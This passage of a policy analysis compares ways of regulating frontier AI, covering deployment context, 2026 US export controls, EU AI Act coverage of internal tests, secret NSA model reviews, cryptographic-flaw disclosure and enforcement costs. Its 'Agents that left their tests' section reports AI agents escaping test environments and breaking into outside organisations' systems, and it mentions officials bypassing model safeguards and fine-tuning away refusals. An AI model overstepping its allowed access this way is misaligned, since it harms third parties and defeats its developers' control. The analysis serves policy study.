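The required safeguards must also be achievable. If the agencies demanded SL5 for the most dangerous models today, no developer could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban until secure facilities were ready, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. Some people would welcome that, but others would press the agencies to accept SL4 for now or to define the top level so that no existing model reached it.

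## How each design treats deployment context

Kelly's hazard levels would describe what a model can do, regardless of where it runs. The harm a model causes also depends on its deployment context, which matters a great deal for a use-based tier but hardly at all for a duty to guard model weights.

### One model in four places

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model called Larch with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer earns more than $500 million a year and does business in both California and the EU. It therefore owes the fuller duties under SB 53 and, once Larch is on the EU market, the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Larch is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and it ends up in four places:

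- An insurer's programmers use a coding assistant that a software firm has built on Larch.
- The insurer's personnel department uses another firm's tool, also built on Larch, to rank job applicants.
- Months before release, the developer's own researchers use Larch as an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself with software tools.
- A thief copies the weights and runs them on rented chips.

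| Situation | Security-first duties | Duties under the AI Act's tiers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | The developer guards the weights and looks for misuse | The developer reduces systemic risks; the software firm and the insurer owe little | A firm that weakens Larch's safeguards may have no duties for the result |
| Ranking applicants | The same, with nothing on fairness | The tool's maker owes the high-risk duties and the insurer must monitor the tool, from December 2027 | Unfair rejections before then; under a pure security law, unfair rejections at any time |
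| Agent inside the developer | The developer guards the weights against outsiders and its own staff | Disputed | Harm the agent does without any thief |
| Stolen copy | The developer should have prevented the theft | The thief has duties on paper | Almost everything the thief does |

The Act doesn't list coding as a high-risk use, so the insurer's programmers can use their assistant with few formalities. It is weaker on changes the software firm may make to Larch before the insurer uses it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Larch, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and removing a model's refusals takes only a tiny fraction of that. A firm with access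 to the weights could therefore remove them without becoming a provider, which leaves Larch's developer to foresee the change in its own risk assessment.

A security-first law deals with this better if the developer keeps Larch's weights private and lets customers adapt the model only through a service it controls. The developer can then inspect a customer's training examples and cut off the customer's access, which it can't do if it publishes the weights.

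More parties share responsibility for the hiring tool. The firm that makes it must meet the long list of high-risk duties. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) explains that the insurer, as deployer, must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the tool, and report serious incidents to both the maker and the authorities. This division makes sense because only the insurer knows how its staff use the ranking, for example whether anyone reads the applications at the bottom.

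But the fault may lie in Larch itself, which neither company trained. The Act requires Larch's developer to give both companies documentation and, because the model poses systemic risk, to keep monitoring it after release. CERRE points out that providers of less capable models have no comparable monitoring duty. A toolmaker that chose a cheaper model of this kind would have to find the model's faults largely on its own.

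The insurer can also take on the toolmaker's duties by accident. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If a personnel manager asks an ordinary chatbot to rank CVs, the insurer may have to complete a conformity assessment, and the manager probably won't know that.

Larch's months inside its developer are normal for a frontier model. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and cites a METR estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. SB 53 explicitly covers this period. The EU position is much less clear, and recent incidents have led to an active dispute about it.

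If Larch is stolen, EU law treats the thief as a deployer, but that will not deter a criminal gang, so it is more useful to ask what the developer owes. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that EU product liability law lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. A security duty makes that examination possible. If the law had required SL4 for Larch and the developer had stopped at SL3, the developer would have breached its duty whatever its intentions.

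### What context reveals and who can hide it

The main argument for considering context, which also underlies use-based tiers, is that the same ability can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. A rule on Larch's ability to find software flaws would have to permit both repairs and break-ins or forbid both, and forbidding both would leave the insurer's software unrepaired.

Context also determines how much a mistake matters. If Larch writes a faulty line of code, the programmers' tests will often catch it, but if it misjudges a job application, nobody may check its assessment. Some harms can't be found by examining the model alone. For example, whether a ranking of applicants discriminates depends on who applied, what the job requires and how the employer uses the scores.

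The first argument against relying on context is that developers cannot foresee every use of their models. Larch's developer can list a hundred likely uses and still miss the personnel manager with the pile of CVs. Users can also misdescribe what they are doing. For example, an intruder can claim to be the insurer's programmer, or split an attack into requests that each look like routine maintenance.

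A developer can try to infer the context from the conversation, but when attackers are rare, even accurate screening blocks mostly honest requests. Suppose Larch gets a million requests to look for software flaws, and 100 come from attackers. A screening program that catches 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would block 90 malicious requests and 9,999 honest ones, or about 111 honest requests for each malicious one. If the developer relaxes the screening to block fewer honest requests, more attackers get through.

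Verifying customers would help, because attackers should be rarer among verified security teams. The developer could then screen those teams lightly and everyone else strictly. But this works only if the checks are hard to fool, and it gives the developer a lot of information about its customers.

None of this affects the thief, who has removed the screening program along with every other condition of use. Rules based on deployment context therefore suit people and organizations that can be found and have something to lose, such as employers, hospitals and software firms. Such rules work poorly against people who hide, so the law has to act on the model or its developer instead.

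### The June export controls

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models directly, regardless of how customers were using them. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

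The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the day the order arrived. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to tell who was a foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

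Anthropic obeyed but disagreed, saying that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The company conceded that no developer can currently make safeguards impossible to bypass, so it argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

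The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers began regaining access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The order's great advantage was speed. Officials did not have to identify any dangerous customers or predict what they might do, and Anthropic was removing access by that evening. Officials then had 18 days to study the problem while nobody outside the company could exploit it. If the bypass had unlocked all of the models' capabilities, those days might have been very valuable.

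But the order was badly targeted because it restricted access by nationality, which is a weak indicator of intent. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian hospital's security team could not. In practice everyone lost access, including people who used the models to repair software and the many customers who had already complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad.

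Some invented figures show when such a blunt measure is worth its cost. Suppose 200 million people use a model, 2,000 of them are dangerous, and each user loses $1 a day without it. A complete shutdown costs $200 million a day. A narrower measure blocks only work on computer security. It costs $2 million a day but stops just 200 of the dangerous users, because the others disguise what they are doing. If each dangerous user would do *h* dollars of harm a day, the net daily benefits are

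shutdown: 2,000*h* − 200 million

narrow measure: 200*h* − 2 million.

The shutdown is better only if *h* is above $110,000. If nine in ten of the dangerous users could switch to another model with the same ability, *h* would have to be above $1.1 million.

Whether the order made sense therefore depends largely on Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not set out the opposing case in its letter. The lifting of the order doesn't show whether the claim was true either, since Commerce could have concluded that the danger was small or that Anthropic had dealt with it. The control on the model was quick and complete, but the burden fell almost entirely on people who had done nothing wrong, and it would have been useless against a stolen copy.

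### Agents that left their tests

Neither the order nor the customer checks it prompted would have prevented the other notable failures of 2026, in which the developers were running the models themselves. In May, OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, followed in July. One of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations while the company was testing it. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of the exercise. Soares reports the RubyGems and Google cases.

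These cases resemble the months Larch spent inside its developer, and neither design covers them well. Nobody had stolen any weights and no customer had chosen a use, so neither a law against theft nor a use-based tier applied. The organisations that were broken into were neither providers nor deployers, just as a rejected job applicant is neither.

In this case, one company trained the model, chose the test, built the environment and ran the agent, so the chain of responsibility is short. But it is disputed whether EU law imposes any duty on that company.

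### Whether the AI Act covers a test

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to providers who place a model on the EU market, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a company can't assume a model it never sells is outside the Act. Andrš points out that OpenAI, in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, said an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role".

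A model can fall under the Act when it is built into the provider's own system. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage, the model counts as placed on the market once the provider puts that system into service. Pistillo thinks this covers much internal use, because a model needs surrounding software before it can do useful work. The recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

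According to the law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, the Act covers a financial company's model that helps staff advise clients, even if clients never use it themselves, but not a model that helps employees draft internal reports. An agent that helps build the developer's next commercial model is somewhere between these two cases. Pistillo adds that, under a complete exclusion, the Act could oddly apply to in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

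Two research exclusions may exempt a model that would otherwise be covered. Article 2(6), in the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service.

A model that a company trains to sell will fail the strict "sole purpose" test, even if researchers use the model first. OpenAI's internal-only model has a better claim to passing, but Pistillo doubts that all research inside an AI company counts as scientific under the Act, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research.

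To decide what counts as scientific research, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which limits the term to work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, but improving the training process for the next product would not. An experiment in which the model breaks into another company would be hard to call controlled. The analogy is loose, as Pistillo admits. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law sets no size limit on research.

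The exclusion for work before release fits the incidents better, because it explicitly covers testing. In October, lawyers argued that it exempts the tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On Pistillo's reading, the exclusion ends as soon as the company puts a system into service for its own staff. A test of Larch before anyone used it would then be exempt, but a test after researchers had adopted it for daily work might not be.

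Article 2(8) also does not protect testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it complies. That describes a planned trial better than an escape, even one that involved Hugging Face's real servers. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) argues that the vagueness of "real-world testing" and "sole purpose" could create loopholes, and that reading the exclusions too narrowly could obstruct legitimate research.

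The European Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Its guidelines take the same position, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Gori, however, describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment when a product goes on the market, and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

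The two views are easier to reconcile for a model that the company later sells. The company is then a provider, and officials can judge whether it properly assessed the risks during development, including the risk that an agent would escape, rather than judging the test itself. For a model that the company only uses internally, the argument has to rest on Recital 97, and a recital can only help to interpret the law's articles. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have the stronger defence for the model that played the larger part in the Hugging Face break-in, if that model was as separate from the company's products as "internal-only" implies.

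### The Commission's inquiries

The AI Office enforces these rules for the Commission. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Constantin describes a wider round of requests to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. The first topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The Commission is thus using "security" to cover containing models as well as preventing their theft.

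Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officials wanted to know more about the break-ins and whether any victims were based in the EU. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission would not have to treat the tests as releases. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

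OpenAI may have a separate problem over RubyGems. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the company failed to submit a report the Act required on the May incident. If so, the Commission is assuming that at least some duties apply to what happens during a test.

Even if the Commission establishes that the Act applies, its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market are poorly suited to internal models, which have no customers to withdraw them from. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggests that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

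California's SB 53 has the opposite problem. It clearly covers internal use, whether or not a research agent is on the market, but it requires large developers to manage only catastrophic risks from that use. A developer could comply by carefully assessing those risks and still let an agent access a few companies' servers without authorization. The EU's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum level of harm, so if the Commission wins the argument about testing, it will be able to examine much smaller failures.

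## Where secrecy and public disclosure conflict

If the Commission gets to examine a failed test, it will have to decide how much to publish. An account of how an agent escaped would help other developers prevent similar escapes, but it might also help someone who wants an agent to escape.

Security agencies usually want to keep tests, weaknesses and protective measures secret, but risk-tier and transparency laws depend on outsiders seeing this information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the AI Act requires providers to write documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on their models. But the AI Act also allows some secrecy, since police and border-control systems are registered in a closed section of the EU's database.

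In the earlier example of a thief with two targets, the expected loss was 24 if the thief knew how well each developer guarded its model, but 2 if the thief knew only what the models were worth. Secrecy greatly reduces the expected loss here, as long as it lasts, but it also stops anyone else from noticing that model B is badly protected. If an inspector noticed and made the developer cut the thief's chance of stealing model B from 30% to 2.5%, the expected loss would be 2 for either model, and what the thief knew would no longer matter.

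### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its rules for frontier models address one dangerous ability, attacking computer systems. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing this ability and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order itself gives no threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

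The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period comes before release to the partners, so the public may wait longer. It is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days.

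The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misclassified its model can't use the order to challenge the decision in court. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish even a summary.

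The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Outsiders can partly check for the first problem by asking the developers, but they can't check for the other two while the criteria and reviews are secret.

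### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its AI framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The testing metrics were also secret, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. After officials met technology companies on 4 August, it emerged that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

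By then, more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release the framework, partly on competition grounds. Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

The exemption may leave some of those developers with nothing to comply with. But a company can't safely rely on an exemption it hasn't read, and "lower-cost" could mean almost anything. A start-up that wants to train a strong coding model needs to know early whether the NSA will ask to see it, because it could lose a customer over a month's delay. It can ask the government, but a larger competitor that saw the preview may already know.

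Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which kinds of flaw the NSA expects models to find. A general description of the threshold would give away much less. For example, the agency could say that the threshold covers any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. That would be of little use to a hacker, but it would let outsiders debate whether the threshold is in the right place.

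### Mandatory review by the NSA

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs the House Commission on AI, called the June order a step in the right direction but said that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). He argued that developers must share dangerous models with the government and relevant infrastructure operators before release.

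On 18 September he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The table uses Mills's (2026) description of the bill in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in June 2026 | Not enacted |
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for the most powerful models |
| Abilities under review | Cyber capabilities | Cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
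| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Full NSA access before release |

The bill would close the first gap the Congressional Research Service lists, because no developer of a covered model could decline the review. It would also cover weapons that the order's tests leave out. But giving the NSA access does not inform the public, and a mandatory review could be as secret as a voluntary one.

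Secrecy is harder to justify when the law requires review. A company that can't find out the rules can stay out of a voluntary scheme but not a mandatory one, so under a mandatory scheme it has a stronger claim to published criteria and some way to appeal.

The present scheme may already be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he doesn't name. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government's approach is smart overall. If he is right, officials have been using something close to the licensing power that the order disclaims, and outsiders can't tell whether they treated competing companies alike. By contrast, the June export order,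 despite its faults, became public the day Anthropic received it.

### The cryptography dispute

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take too long to solve. Engineers are now replacing some older systems with post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand future quantum computers. AI has become good at looking for weaknesses in both the older and the post-quantum systems.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this could be an ideal time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because public attacks would show which new cryptographic standards deserve confidence.

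Publication also let outsiders check the work. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

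On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA, one of the three, issued its own notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The statements can both be true, since a significant threat need not be immediate, but a hospital would have struggled to tell from the notices how quickly to replace its systems.

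The next day the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team coordinating with the agency. The story, summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

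On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the text of any request the agency made. The accounts may be compatible if the agency asked for a smaller, better-guarded team and doesn't consider that slowing AI.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and exact timelines. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and they brought forward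 their own move to post-quantum systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The statement does not mention any request to pause.

### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts much of this caution. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes responsible disclosure as essential when people need time to assess a flaw and protect their systems. But Goldwasser objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

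The joint statement offers some support for her second point. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third could probably do the same. But both are leading American developers with enormous computing resources, so their experience is weaker evidence of how quickly a foreign government would do so.

The case for a pause is stronger if the main danger is theft. Research that nobody has done can't be stolen, and neither company can reliably keep out a leading intelligence service. But a pause would not remove existing findings, and it would delay the discovery of other flaws that defenders need to know about. The reported small team is a more reasonable compromise because it reduces the number of people and computers a spy could target while the work continues.

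A rough calculation helps to separate the question of research from the question of disclosure. Suppose an adversary has a constant chance *r* of finding a flaw each month, and defenders need *T* months to replace the vulnerable systems. The average number of months in which the adversary can use the flaw is

*T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*.

The part after the minus sign is the average time, up to *T*, before the adversary finds it. The figures below are invented.

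| Policy | Monthly chance of discovery | Months to replace systems | Average months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 3% | 36 | 14 |
| Warn the public but withhold the method | 4% | 12 | 2.5 |
| Publish the method | Adversary has it at once | 12 | 12 |
| Warn the public, but nobody hurries | 4% | 36 | 17 |

The warning slightly helps the adversary, who now knows there is something to find, but the benefit of faster replacement far outweighs this. If the warning doesn't speed up replacement, it does more harm than silence. The choice between silence and full publication depends on the adversary's chance of discovery. At 0.5% a month, silence would leave only about three months of exposure, far less than publication.

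On these assumptions, the December approach of warning people but withholding the method is good if organisations act on the warning. The calculation leaves out messages that an adversary has already recorded, which new encryption can't protect. It also assumes that the warning is accurate, which the public can't check.

The NSA's two jobs complicate decisions about disclosure. A flaw that endangers American banks might also let the agency read foreign messages, so it could have a reason to keep the flaw secret. In December, it instead urged a faster move to safer systems. But a rule that leaves the choice entirely to the agency would still depend on it choosing well every time.

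### Redaction and cleared outsiders

Publishing redacted documents is one way to reduce the conflict. SB 53 lets a developer remove material from its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed information for five years.

Redaction works well for details such as a server's location or the wording of a dangerous test question, but badly when the hidden fact is that the protection is poor. A company with two isolated copies of its weights can describe them fairly safely, but one with a forgotten copy on an ordinary server has a real security reason to say nothing. Redaction may therefore hide the most in the cases that most need attention, unless someone outside the company can read the unredacted version.

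The joint statement has the same limits as a redacted document. It gives organisations useful advice about what to install but does not name an algorithm. It also does not make clear whether the findings affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's transaction signatures. The Rupture Brief reports that the price of bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Attackers can also learn from the advice. If the remedy is to adopt the new standards, they will look for weaknesses in what those standards replace.

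Outsiders can verify some claims about a secret attack without learning how it works. For example, a mathematician could create a new key pair, give a company only the public key, and see whether the company can recover the private key. This test works for a complete attack on a small key, but someone has to read the argument if the claim is about an improvement that would still need an enormous amount of computing.

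That person could be a cleared outsider, such as an academic cryptographer with permission to see classified work. Cleared assessors could also check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently, and publish how many reviews took place and how many mistakes they found. They would make it much harder for an agency or a company to hide an error by calling it sensitive.

But the government grants the clearances, so it would have some control over who examines its work. Each additional holder of the secret also makes a leak more likely. If each holder had an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five holders and 33% with twenty. The Congressional Research Service raises the related concern that federal systems full of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

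Assessors with security clearances are also better at finding mistakes than at deciding what the rule should be. They can establish that the NSA wrongly approved a model, but how much hacking ability the country should tolerate is a political question, and voters can't judge it without knowing roughly where the threshold is. The agency could publish a rough description of the threshold and yearly totals of its decisions while keeping the tests themselves classified.

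Secrecy about cryptographic flaws can also be temporary. Once most organisations have replaced the vulnerable systems, the companies can publish their methods and let other researchers look for mistakes. Secrecy about how a developer guards its weights has no similar end point, because the developer may use the same defences for its next model.

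## Who enforces the rules and what they cost

Every rule on frontier AI needs someone to check compliance, and assessors with security clearances are hard to find. The regulator pays for staff, tests and inspections, while the company pays for controls, paperwork and any product delays. The same rule can cost one much more than the other. Self-assessment, for example, costs a regulator almost nothing until someone files a complaint.

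A security-first regulator oversees few companies but must know a great deal about each. Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. To judge whether one of them could keep out an intelligence service, the government needs people who know how such services work. It has some of these people, as well as weapons experts, but Khan points out that it lacks access to the models, the newest testing methods and the developers' own talent. Its agencies also have no usable way to share secret information with the people who test models.

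The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and their auditors, according to Rep. Trahan's office. CAISI could also pay critical experts above the normal federal scale. If it spent all $100 million on five laboratories, that would be $20 million each per year, but it would also have other work, such as writing standards.

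Inspectors for use-based tiers can be less specialised, but regulators need many more of them. An official doesn't need a security clearance to check whether the maker of an exam-scoring system kept its logs, but thousands of companies may sell or use such systems.

### Who supervises what in Europe

The AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the Commission. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of bodies that check toys and machinery, supervise most AI systems. Financial supervisors normally cover the systems banks use to judge borrowers, and data protection authorities usually cover those the police use. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can also supervise a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company made both.

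The Commission estimated when it proposed the Act in 2021 that each member state would need between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff. That is too few to examine every hiring tool before it goes on sale, which helps to explain why most Annex III providers assess themselves. Outside bodies assess AI in medical devices and some other products, whose manufacturers already pay for such checks. Officials mostly act on other systems after they are sold. They can demand a provider's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code.

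A company that uses a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches the limit is €15 million or 3%, and for giving the authorities misleading information it is €7.5 million or 1%. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones.

The fine may not matter much to a small company. Suppose a national authority oversees 5,000 high-risk systems and examines 100 a year, so each has a 2% chance of inspection. A provider with a turnover of €2 million can pay at most €60,000 for breaking the high-risk rules. Its expected fine is at most €1,200 a year, far less than compliance is likely to cost. Losing the product is a bigger threat. If the authority could remove the company's only system from the market, the same 2% chance would mean an expected loss of €40,000 in annual sales. Complaints from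 users would make inspection more likely for the worst systems, and schools could put even more pressure on providers by refusing to buy a scorer without proof of compliance.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider for documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through its software interface or source code. If it finds a problem, it can demand changes or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can also fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a global turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

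The Commission can also impose these fines for refusing access or giving incorrect answers. In its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, it can therefore penalise a company for misleading it without first proving that a test broke the rules on systemic risk. Because one office does the work, 27 countries don't each have to hire people who can analyse a frontier model in depth.

### The cost estimates of 2021

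The best-known estimates of what the AI Act would cost companies date from the original proposal. They are now mostly of historical interest, and people often quote them without saying which costs they include.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one average high-risk system, worth about €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Verifying that the system complies | €3,000 to €7,500 |
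| Human oversight, paid by the system's user | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |
| A new quality management system for the whole company | €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year |

The first three figures come from the Commission's proposal. Excluding the cost of oversight, they total between 5% and 9% of the AI system's value. The last figure comes from a supporting study by the research institute CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. It applies only to a company that has no quality management system, so it would not apply to a maker of medical devices, which would already have one.

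The same study estimated that the technical requirements would cost about €29,000 per system, or 17% of the system's value. This estimate includes human oversight and is for a company starting from nothing. The Commission, which arrived at a lower figure, counted oversight separately and allowed for work that companies would do anyway.

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the estimate applied the 17% to all spending on AI, although most systems would not be high-risk. The Commission expected 5 to 15% of systems to be high-risk. If those systems also accounted for 5 to 15% of spending, the same method would put the cost at between €1.6 billion and €4.7 billion.

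None of these studies estimated the cost of the law as passed, which added rules for general-purpose models and changed the duties for high-risk systems. The researchers also assumed that a company builds and controls its own software. A start-up that now builds its exam scorer on someone else's language model has to test behaviour it can't fully explain, which may cost more. On the other hand, AI can draft much of the documentation. Better estimates will probably have to wait for the missing technical standards, because companies don't yet know which tests they will have to run.

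### Reports and fines in the United States

American frontier laws focus on a few large developers, so paperwork is a small share of those companies' spending. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The laws and bills differ more in how quickly a developer must report problems, who checks its work and how much it pays for a violation.

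| Law or bill | Outside check | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed private verifier | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million a day |
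| FRONTIER Act, July text | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |

Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports, but its main addition is annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, although Congress has passed no law requiring them to do so.

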